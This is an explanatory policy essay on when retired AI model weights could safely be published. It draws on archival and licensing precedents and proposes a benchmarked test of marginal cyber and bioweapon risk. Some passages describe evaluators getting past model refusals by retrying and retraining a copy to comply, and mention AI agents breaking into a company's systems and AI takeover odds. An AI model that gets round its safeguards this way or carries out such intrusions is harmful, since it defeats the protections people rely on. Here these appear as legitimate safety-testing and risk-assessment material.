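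A president's departure from office is easier to track. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, people can request a former president's records five years after he leaves, and he can restrict some categories for up to twelve years. Joe Biden left on 20 January 2025, so requests can begin in January 2030 and his restrictions must lapse by January 2037. Classified papers can stay closed for longer. The Constitution limits how long a president can serve, so he cannot postpone his departure indefinitely.

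Companies can often avoid the events that trigger a release under their contracts. In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code, the human-readable text of its program, with a neutral agent, who gives it to the supplier's customers if the supplier fails so that they can maintain the software themselves. The usual trigger is insolvency, but a struggling supplier may sell itself to a competitor or dismiss its engineers without becoming insolvent. American bankruptcy law also tends to block clauses that take effect merely because a company has gone bankrupt. Lawyers therefore add other triggers, such as a failure to provide support for a stated number of days.

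Even then, the supplier can usually dispute the release, and the agent waits for an arbitrator to decide. Customers have sometimes found that the deposit was years old or lacked a component, so escrow agents sell a service that checks whether the deposited code runs. A model archive would need the same check, because a weight file is of little use without working code and the right settings.

Anthropic's pledge to store its weights lasts only as long as the company. An escrow agreement could fill this gap by passing the weights to a named custodian if Anthropic closed, without opening them to the public.

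### When comparable information is already open

The closest precedent for archived models is American intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. Such information begins as Restricted Data. The Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence can agree to move it into the ordinary classified system so that intelligence agencies can share it. The 2009 order then ties its opening to an event, the opening of "comparable information concerning the United States nuclear program", unless the Secretary of Energy decides otherwise.

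The reasoning is that once the United States has published a fact about its own reactors, it gains little by hiding the same fact about another country's. The secretary can decide otherwise in exceptional cases, such as when a harmless figure would reveal which foreign scientist supplied it. An archived model could be opened on similar grounds once a comparable model was available to download.

The rule has been difficult to apply to individual documents. Until 2010, agencies handled these papers much like other secrets, and nothing on the page showed that they were exempt from automatic declassification (Federal Register, 2018). A reviewer could have opened one at 25 years without knowing that a different trigger applied. The 2010 directive gave the papers their own label and banned automatic opening until the Department of Energy removes that label.

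This rule protects the secrets but makes the trigger less reliable. Under the regulations on eCFR, a department official determines whether the information can be published without undue risk, and the order sets no deadline for that decision. The foreign information could stay closed for years after the comparable American information opened, because nobody had connected the two. An archive that borrowed this rule would have to name the abilities to be compared, label the model with them, and have somebody check on fixed dates.

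### Software licences with a date built in

Some software companies publish their code but restrict its commercial use for a few years. The Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, lets the publisher name a date when a standard open-source licence takes over. The switch happens on that date or four years after the version's release, whichever comes first. HashiCorp adopted this licence in 2023 for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing servers. The Functional Source License, which the software company Sentry introduced the same year, switches to an open-source licence after two years.

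These dates bind the publisher, whereas Musk's promise about Grok 3 did not bind xAI. The publisher grants the future rights on the day it releases the code, and the Functional Source License states that this grant is irrevocable. The company does not have to remember the date or approve anything when it arrives, and a new owner can't cancel the grant. Each version also has its own opening date, so later updates don't delay the opening of older versions.

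The method works because users already have the code. A licence to use a weight file is useless if the company holds the only copies and never releases them. To get the same effect, the company would have to deposit the weights with a custodian and irrevocably instruct it to publish them on the date, subject to the safety test. This creates another copy to guard, so it makes sense only for models whose theft would do limited harm.

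These licences set a short period, two to four years, because they protect sales. If the period turns out to be too short, the company loses some customers and nobody is hurt. Weights closed to protect trade secrets could safely follow the same pattern, but a date fixed in advance is a poor guide to when a model's knowledge of pathogens will stop being dangerous.

### The Kennedy assassination records

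Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* revived public suspicion about the murder of President John F. Kennedy in 1963. Congress responded with the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act, which set a deadline for releasing the records. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 26 October 1992.

The Act gathered the government's records of the murder in one collection at the National Archives, with a presumption that they would open immediately. An independent five-member board, the Assassination Records Review Board, could postpone the release of particular passages to protect, for example, living informants, intelligence methods and personal privacy. For each postponement, it had to recommend a time or an event after which the passage could open. The board worked from 1994 to 1998 and voted on more than 27,000 documents that had previously been released with deletions.

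Regardless of these separate triggers, every record had to be public in full by 26 October 2017, 25 years after the Act became law, unless the president certified that release would cause an identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest. The Act did not specify how many times a president could postpone release, or for how long.

| Date | What the president or the archive did |
|---|---|
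| 26 October 2017 | Trump released 2,891 documents and gave agencies six months to review the rest |
| April 2018 | The archive posted about 19,000 more, many with deletions, and Trump set a new date of October 2021 |
| October 2021 | Biden cited the pandemic and moved the date to December 2022, with a partial release in between |
| December 2022 | The archive posted about 13,000 documents, and Biden allowed another six months for some of the rest |
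| June 2023 | Biden certified the remaining deletions and left them to plans drawn up by the agencies |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump ordered officials to produce a plan for full release within 15 days |
| 18 March 2025 | The archive began posting the files without the deletions, about 63,000 pages on the first day |

The agencies had known about the 2017 deadline for 25 years, yet they asked for deletions as it fell due, and Trump wrote that he had no choice but to accept them rather than risk irreversible harm. A president with unfinished reviews will nearly always choose delay, because he can't take back a paper once it is released. The deadline still had an effect, since tens of thousands of documents came out in the five years after it, but those who wanted to withhold something faced no penalty for being late.

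Biden's plans replaced the final date with events. Each agency had to describe the events or circumstances that would open its remaining passages, and the National Declassification Center was to release the passages as these occurred. The Mary Ferrell Foundation, which runs an online archive about the assassination, had already sued over the delays. The plans were a reasonable way to protect a source who was still alive, but the public would have had to trust the agencies to report when an event had happened. They were in force for about nineteen months before Trump's second order superseded them.

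The final opening was too abrupt. On 17 March 2025 Trump announced that the files would come out the next day. They contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of whom had worked for congressional inquiries in the 1970s and were still alive. Americans use these numbers to identify themselves to banks and employers, so a thief can use one to borrow money in someone else's name. One of those exposed, the lawyer Joseph diGenova, said he would sue. The White House promised help, including new numbers and credit monitoring.

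When the Kennedy assassination files were released in 2025, the murder was more than sixty years old, but the staff lists in the files were less than fifty years old, short of the 72 years for which the government closes a census. Earlier reviewers had redacted both intelligence sources and personal details, and the 2025 release removed both kinds of redaction at once. Trump had the authority to decide that the intelligence no longer mattered, but that decision should not have settled whether to release the personal details, which had their own timetable.

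A trigger for releasing a model should therefore start a short preparation period, perhaps ninety days, in which staff run the privacy checks and outsiders can object. The government could at least offer new Social Security numbers to the people exposed in 2025, but a company could not replace the home addresses in a weight file it had already published.

### Combining a date with an event

A schedule can put a date and an event together in two ways, and they fail in opposite directions.

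An item that can open only after a minimum period has passed and an event has occurred stays closed if the event never happens or nobody reports it. The British rule for communications with the monarch, which depends partly on the monarch's death, works this way.

Closed material that opens at the *earlier* of an event and a final deadline will open eventually, even if nobody checks whether the event has happened. A newly classified American record marked to open on an event works this way if it is worth keeping permanently, because the 25-year rule applies even when the event has not happened. The Kennedy Act had the same structure, and so does the Business Source License, except that the license uses a date instead of an event. The 2009 order extended the principle to exempted records, and the Federation of American Scientists traced the order's "drop dead" date for secrecy to recommendations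 from the public.

Triggers that depend on the newest item in a group also need a limit. American papers kept as a block open 25 years after the date of the newest paper. The 2010 directive now limits a block to papers dated within ten years of the oldest, so the oldest can wait no more than about 35 years. A family of models could have a similar limit, set in months.

Drafters can also combine a minimum closure, an event and a final date. Suppose a company retires a model in January 2027 and decides to release it once downloadable models have caught up with it, but no sooner than two years after retirement and no later than six. The model would then open between January 2029 and January 2033.

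| When downloadable models catch up | Later of minimum period and event | Earlier of event and final date | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | January 2029 | June 2028 | January 2029 |
| June 2030 | June 2030 | June 2030 | June 2030 |
| Never | Never | January 2033 | January 2033 |

The combined rule has the best dates, but the outcome in the bottom row is dangerous for weights. If downloadable models have still not caught up after six years, the archived model may be one of the few that should stay closed. The final date should therefore force the outside panel to make a decision, with fresh test results and published reasons, and any extension should have its own end date. The Kennedy deadline did not require an end date for extensions. Telling whether downloadable models have caught up is harder, and the schedule has to settle how to do it before anyone relies on that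 event.

### What kind of trigger the companies have chosen

None of the companies' statements about old models combines a date with an event, and some contain neither.

| Statement | Trigger | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2025, on Grok 3 | Date, about six months later | No penalty for missing it |
| Musk, February 2025, on earlier Grok models | Event, when the next version is fully out | xAI decides when a version is fully out |
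| Anthropic on storing weights | Event, the end of the company, which ends the promise | Does not lead to opening |
| Altman on open models following "a few years later" | None | Names no model |

In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature and stable, probably within a few months. xAI released the weights in August, after launching Grok 4. Outsiders could not tell when Grok 3 became stable, so they could not show that xAI was late. Musk's date for opening Grok 3 was clearer, so everyone could see that he had missed it.

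The holder also controls when a model is retired, although retirement looks like a more objective event. If the closure period ran from retirement, a company could delay its start for years by keeping an old model available to a single customer. Counting from the model's first public release removes this temptation, because the company wants to release the model early. The minimum period would then have to be longer, since it would run while the model was still on sale. A company that kept a model in service beyond the minimum could ask for an extension.

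## Testing whether a model's capabilities have become commonplace

A schedule that releases a retired model once downloadable models have caught up requires a way to test whether they have. Overall benchmark scores are not enough, because they mostly measure abilities other than the few that make an old model dangerous. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that publishing a model would add to the harm people can already do with available tools.

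A test of marginal risk should compare an archived model only with help that people can get without anyone's permission. A closed model on a company's servers may be far more capable, but the company can refuse questions and ban users, so its existence does not make an archived model safe to publish.

Marginal risk can also be low while total risk is high. If ten downloadable models can already help someone break into a hospital's network, an eleventh adds little risk, but the hospital is still in danger.

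### Running the comparison test

The comparison test gives the archived model and the best downloadable models the same tasks, then checks whether the archived model could be better by more than a set margin. The outside panel should choose the domains, the number of tasks and the margin before anyone sees a result. The domains should always include computer intrusion and biological and chemical weapons. The model should have to pass in each domain separately, since a weak score in chemistry does not offset a strong one in computer intrusion.

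Government testers already track which open-weight (downloadable) model is strongest in some domains. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks in mid-2026. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed. But such findings soon go out of date. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it beat GLM-5.2.

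The panel should choose its comparison models shortly before the test. If it tries several and keeps the highest score, that score will probably be partly luck, which makes the archived model look safer than it is. Retesting the top scorer on new tasks removes that bias.

Every model should be tested with its safeguards off. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the American closed models they tested, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attempted the attacks without this step. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, occasionally refused, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying. The keeper of an archived model should go further and retrain a copy to comply, since any remaining refusals would lower its score.

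A model's score also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, it is allowed to use. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Testers should therefore give the archived and downloadable models the same token budget, number of attempts and software tools. Even an old model should get today's tools, because whoever downloads it will use them.

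When a release test compares an archived model with open-weight models, underestimating the archived model is the more serious error because it could put a dangerous model on the internet permanently. Underestimating the open-weight models would keep a harmless model closed for a few extra months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not adapt its methods to them. A company that wants to publish has a reason not to test its own model hard, so outsiders should be able to see how the testers evaluated it.

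The tasks should be private and new. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. An archived model may also predate a public test that newer models have trained on. Public tasks would therefore overstate the downloadable models' capabilities relative to the archived model's, making it too easy to justify releasing the archived model.

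The margin is the largest lead over the best downloadable model that the panel will tolerate in an archived model. With a margin of zero, an archived model that only equalled the best downloadable one would almost always stay closed, because a finite test can't rule out a tiny lead. A large margin could allow the release of a model that is significantly more dangerous. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

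An eight-point lead on the first test thus coincided with a substantial lead on the second. Five points seems a reasonable starting margin for hacking, but the margin should be smaller for biological weapons, where one success could kill a great many people.

### An invented case

Suppose the panel tests an archived model on 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 40 while the best downloadable model solves 46. The lower score isn't enough to show that publishing the archived model is safe, because the tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might try, and the archived model might have scored higher on a different 100.

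The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to another. If the models solve shares *p* and *q* of *n* tasks each, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. Here it is the square root of 0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.46 × 0.54/100, or about 7.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here 13.7 points, on either side of the measured difference.

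| Tasks per model | Archived model solves | Downloadable model solves | Archived model's lead | 95% interval for the lead | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 46 | −6 points | −19.7 to +7.7 | Fails |
| 500 | 200 | 230 | −6 points | −12.1 to +0.1 | Passes |

With 100 tasks, the interval includes a lead of almost 8 points for the archived model, so the model fails the test. With 500 tasks at the same rates, the largest lead in the interval is about a tenth of a point, and the model passes. The first panel had too few tasks to rule out a lead of more than 5 points, so that failure is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

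If the models solved tasks at exactly these rates, 156 tasks per model would be just enough to pass. But results vary by chance, so a panel would need about 320 for an 80% chance of passing such a model. If the two models were equally good, each solving 43% of tasks, the panel would need about 1,500.

Existing test sets are mostly much smaller. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, AISI used 70 for its comparison over time, and Lyptus used 291. With 41 tasks, the downloadable model would have to be roughly 16 points ahead before the archived one could pass. A keeper that wanted to withhold a model could therefore do so by running a small test. The schedule should set a minimum number of tasks and let the panel order more if the result is unclear.

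Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. The calculation above treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Suppose that both models solved the same 36 tasks, the archived model alone solved 4 and the downloadable one alone solved 10. The totals are still 40 and 46, but the models differ on only 14 tasks. Using those 14 tasks, the interval for the archived model's score minus the downloadable model's is −13.2 to +1.2 percentage points, and the archived model passes with 100 tasks. The panel has to choose this method in advance, or somebody will pick whichever calculation gives the preferred answer.

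A model that fails should be retested, perhaps every six months, because downloadable models keep improving. Repeated testing also gives a borderline model more chances to pass by luck. If its true lead exactly equals the margin, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test but nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of four. Using new tasks each time and requiring a second pass to confirm the first would remove most of this added risk.

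### How far behind downloadable models are

Published estimates of the open-weight lag can't replace the test, but they help a keeper judge when a model is likely to pass.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

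The four-month estimate is generous to open models, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of random resamples of the data. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The lenient rule is reasonable for describing a trend, but a release test has to require proof that open models have caught up. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger because companies do not always release their most capable models.

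AISI measured hacking ability directly in mid-2026. On its 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, but AISI gives that result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It says the results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so a keeper can't use them for biology.

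Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months in September. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's fit has that length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast deserves little trust, because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and the other measures don't show the gap closing steadily.

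More recent estimates include some longer lags. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *Open-weight models*, reports a lag of about seven months on reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest figures. Raschka used a benchmark index built for comparisons over time and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

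| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
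| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 93 days; 177 for American models |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in service for sixteen months, so even a seven-month lag would have ended about nine months before it retired. Many archived models should therefore pass this test soon after they retire.

Models that made an unusual leap will probably be the exceptions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The schedule should therefore use the lag to set the date of the first test, and the release decision should depend on the result.

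### Averages can hide a dangerous speciality

Two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in one skill. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 scored half a point below the leading closed model on a test of command-line work. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

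An archived model with that skill could pass a test based on average scores and still give attackers something new. The panel should therefore count serious outcomes separately and set a margin for each. For the worst outcomes, a specialist should review any task that only the archived model completes and judge whether the success was luck or a skill that downloadable models lack. In the invented case above, that would mean reading four transcripts.

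This remedy depends on testers thinking of the speciality beforehand. They can't list every harmful skill, and an old model might have one that nobody looked for. The model's years in public use help, because users will have tried things the testers did not. The keeper should give the panel the records of misuse from that period, with users' details removed.

### One reckless release could lower the bar for everyone

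If one developer publishes a dangerous model without testing it, releasing any weaker archived model adds little risk. A rule that opens models on that basis seems to reward the least careful company. A company could also publish a powerful small model itself and then cite it as the reason to open an old one.

One release doesn't make an ability commonplace. If a reckless developer has already released a model with the same ability, keeping the archived model closed would not undo the damage. But the released model may have an awkward licence, need expensive machines or disappear from the main download sites after a week, leaving copies that only determined people can find. A second, well-documented model from a famous company could reach many more people.

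American secrecy rules treat leaks similarly. Under President Obama's 2009 order, an unauthorised disclosure of the same or similar information does not automatically declassify it. An agency can still declassify the information after a leak, but it has to decide to do so. One reason to keep the official version secret is that publishing it would confirm a report that foreign governments might otherwise doubt. This reason is weak for models, because a stolen weight file works whether or not the company admits it is real. Requiring a decision still makes sense, and it is stricter than the rule that ties foreign nuclear information to comparable American information that is already open.

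A leak or a reckless release should cause the panel to run a comparison test early, but should never be enough on its own to open an archived model. The test should count a downloadable model only if it has been easy to obtain for at least six months. The panel could also require comparable models from two unrelated developers, neither of them the keeper.

The margin creates a slower version of the same problem. Suppose an archive opens a model that is 4 points better than the best downloadable one, and each later candidate is 4 points better than the one before. Each passes a 5-point margin if the test is large enough, but after five openings the best downloadable model is 20 points better than it was at the start. The panel can prevent this by leaving models opened under the schedule out of the comparison.

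### Defences may lag behind

A capability can be commonplace before the people it threatens have prepared for it. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used these published fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. People could therefore use a downloadable model to attack users who were still waiting for an update.

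Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with a wave of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026. He also sees signs that the system is working, since more people are now finding and fixing flaws. A rise in disclosures is therefore ambiguous evidence, because either attackers or defenders could be finding more flaws.

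Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many companies' model weights, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an exchange about such defences. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, because a defence helps only once somebody installs it.

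Weak defences make the models people can already download more dangerous, but releasing an archived model that adds nothing to them leaves a poorly defended hospital no worse off. Comparing the archived model with downloadable ones is therefore still the right test of whether to publish it. The test can be wrong, though, and a mistake does more harm while defences are weak. A waiting period between passing the test and release would reduce that harm. AISI describes the time open-weight models lag behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders, and an archive could add a few months to it for models with strong hacking skills.

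### Cheaper computing brings old models to new users

A model that only large companies can run when it is released may later run on a home computer. Mozilla calculates that the price of using the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. A release that was safe because few people could use the model may become less safe as the cost of running it falls.

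The comparison should include price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An archived model that equals a downloadable one in skill can still be more dangerous if it does the same work on a much cheaper machine. The panel should compare it with both the best downloadable model of any size and the best one that runs on similar hardware.

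This objection is weaker for a large archived model, because most retired flagships were expensive to run and cheaper computing will help the downloadable models at least as much. A small retired model needs a closer look. Mozilla finds that the best open model for a single graphics processor scores 23 index points below the leader, while the best one for a single server scores ten points below. An old model that fits on one processor could therefore outperform the open models that run on the same hardware, even if much better ones are available to people with a server.

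### What a mistake could cost

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. He gave this estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

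Most of the estimated deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total requires a higher chance or some worse pandemics, and he says the harm is concentrated in rare extreme events. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the annual cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low, and another doubted that terrorists try to maximise deaths.

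Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that publishing such models probably does more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30%, and believes that open weights would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. He does not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He would probably oppose releasing models that could speed up AI research by 50%, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help develop new biological weapons.

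The estimate covers the harm from the first dangerous open models, and an archived model that matched them would add only a small fraction of it. The drafter can make better use of the number as an estimate of the harm if the panel wrongly passes a model that turns out to be the first of its kind. It supports a smaller margin and more tasks for biology than for hacking.

The research benefit is also smaller for archived models. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, since most worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use models of 70 billion weights and will use larger ones over time. He also accepts that open weights would be worth much less if companies gave safety researchers better access. A keeper that already offers supervised experiments therefore gives up less research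 by waiting for a clear test result.

### Whether open models should stay behind the frontier

Some companies already apply a rough version of the comparison test to new models, with their own closed models as the standard. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's best closed models. Meta, which had championed open weights, delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns.

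Brooks objected the same month in a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks argues that if open models always trail the frontier, everyone who needs a capable model would have to rent it from a few companies. Users could not inspect the model for hidden faults, adapt it to their work, or keep their data away from the supplier. Developers had already published more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests a large demand for adaptation.

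Brooks also thinks that the restrictions rest on weak evidence, and that a government should limit a general-purpose technology only when it has confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Banks can also block harm by stopping suspicious payments, and laboratories can do so by checking orders for dangerous DNA. In August 2025 Brooks judged that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The hacking results of 2026 make that judgment hard to maintain for computer intrusion, but they don't settle the question for biology.

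The marginal risk of gpt-oss is better measured against the open models of the time than against OpenAI's own models, because the public could not download GPT-5. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an index score of 140.8, against 145.8 for a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. The margins of error overlap, so gpt-oss may have been about as capable, but the scores are no evidence that it raised the general level of downloadable models. A general index can't show whether it added a dangerous speciality.

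Brooks's argument is much stronger for new models than for archived ones. A business loses something every day it can't use the latest model, while a historian who asks for GPT-4o mostly wants that particular model. The comparison test also applies only to harmful skills, so an archived model that writes better dialogue than any downloadable model could still pass, and the public would gain a better writer of dialogue.

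Brooks would accept a rule that developers of frontier models get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as AISI or CAISI, and record how they weighed the foreseeable risks. Under the comparison test, a keeper would have to take the same steps and also meet a pass mark.

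## Withdrawing records after they have been opened

Even a careful comparison test will sometimes pass a model that should have stayed closed. Archives make similar mistakes with paper records, and have sometimes tried to correct them by withdrawing the records from public access. The best-documented attempt began in the United States in 1999.

### How agencies took back open files, 1999–2006

That year, lawyers at the US National Archives noticed papers that looked secret in State Department intelligence files that had been open to researchers since 1995. The original reviewers had marked papers with single letters, which people read differently. "D" could mean "deny" or "declassified", and "R" could mean "release" or "refer". As a result, the archive had opened some papers the reviewers meant to withhold and withheld some they meant to open.

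The archive pulled all 55 boxes, and CIA staff searched them several times, more widely each time. Of the papers they picked out in the first search, they proposed to withhold fewer than 1% entirely and release 32% in full. In the end they withdrew all of those papers, along with about as many that contained no secrets, to hide which ones mattered.

Other searches followed, separate from the hunt for nuclear secrets that Congress had ordered. The CIA and the Air Force argued that reviewers elsewhere in government had failed to recognise their secrets and released them without permission. The National Archives signed a secret agreement with the CIA in 2001 and another with the Air Force in March 2002. The National Security Archive's *Secret Agreement Reveals Covert Program to Hide Reclassification from Public* (2006) quotes the Air Force agreement, which was meant to avoid "the attention and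 researcher complaints" that removals might cause. The slips left in place of the papers were to give no reason for the removal. National Archives staff were to be told why the reviewers were there only if they needed to know. The National Archives later said it had signed both agreements to keep the removals few and quick.

Intelligence historian Matthew Aid discovered the removals in late 2005, when he asked for the 55 boxes and found they had been off the shelves for about six years. He had copied many of the missing documents years earlier, and some were still online, according to Nextgov's *Secret program reclassifies documents* (2006).

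The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that is separate from the US National Archives, published *Declassification in Reverse* on 21 February 2006. In it, Aid (2006) counted about 9,500 documents, or 55,500 pages, removed since the searches began. One was a 1950 intelligence estimate that Chinese intervention in Korea was "not probable" that year, written twelve days before Chinese troops crossed the border. Historians had written about that error for decades. The State Department had already published other removed papers in its volumes of diplomatic documents, and the National Archives had told the Air Force that removing such papers would be self-defeating.

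At a congressional hearing in March, Allen Weinstein, the Archivist of the United States, answered questions about the Air Force agreement by saying it was classified. The government released a censored copy on 10 April.

### What the audit found

The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's secrecy watchdog, published its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* on 26 April 2006. The audit identified ten searches since 1995, which had removed at least 25,315 records. The auditors examined a sample of 1,353. They judged a removal right if at least some of the record clearly still qualified as secret. They judged it wrong if nothing in the record did, or if the agency had broken the rules for making released information secret again.

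| Search | Records removed | Sampled | Rightly removed | Doubtful | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, from 2002 | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, the 55 State Department boxes | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, papers a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
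| Searches the auditors did not sample | 3,262 | 0 | – | – | – |
| All | 25,315 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The 24% figure for wrong removals applies only to the sample, in which small collections counted heavily, though many accounts repeat it as the share of all removals. Weighting each sampled search by the number of records it removed gives about 12% wrong and 17% doubtful. These estimates are still approximate, because the auditors were short of time and often had to sample whatever boxes they could find.

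The share of removals judged right is probably too high for another reason. The auditors asked whether an agency could keep a record secret, but seldom whether it needed to. Many of the CIA's removals qualified only because the list of people who had received a copy included the name of an official from the 1950s. At the Kennedy Library, the auditors approved 98% of the sampled removals. Yet when the library sent its doubtful records to the agencies concerned, they cleared 475 for full release out of the 668 they had ruled on.

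The rules banned agencies from reclassifying released information until 2003, and after that required them to report any reclassification. No agency had reported one before the audit began. The agencies reasoned that information released without its owner's permission was still classified, so withdrawing it was not reclassification. This reasoning apparently did not apply to at least 162 of the records the auditors sampled (12%), including 28 that the CIA itself had released under freedom of information law.

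### The limits on reclassification since 2009

The Archivist halted the removals during the audit and promised that the archive would never again sign a secret agreement of this kind. The agencies accepted interim rules that required them to tell the public about each withdrawal. NARA's *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* was the first of these public lists. Returning the papers took longer, and David noted that more than 930 boxes had still not been returned to the shelves in 2006.

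President Obama's 2009 order then tightened the rules on reclassification. Under section 1.7(c), in the text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, an agency can reclassify information that the government properly declassified and released only if it meets four conditions:

1. The head of the agency approves in writing, after a decision on each document, that reclassification is needed to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security.
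2. The agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.
3. The agency promptly reports the action to the National Security Advisor and ISOO's director.
4. If the document is in the National Archives and the public has been able to use it, the agency head notifies the Archivist, who suspends access until ISOO's director approves or refuses.

ISOO's director should normally decide within 30 days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency head can appeal to the president, and the document stays unavailable in the meantime.

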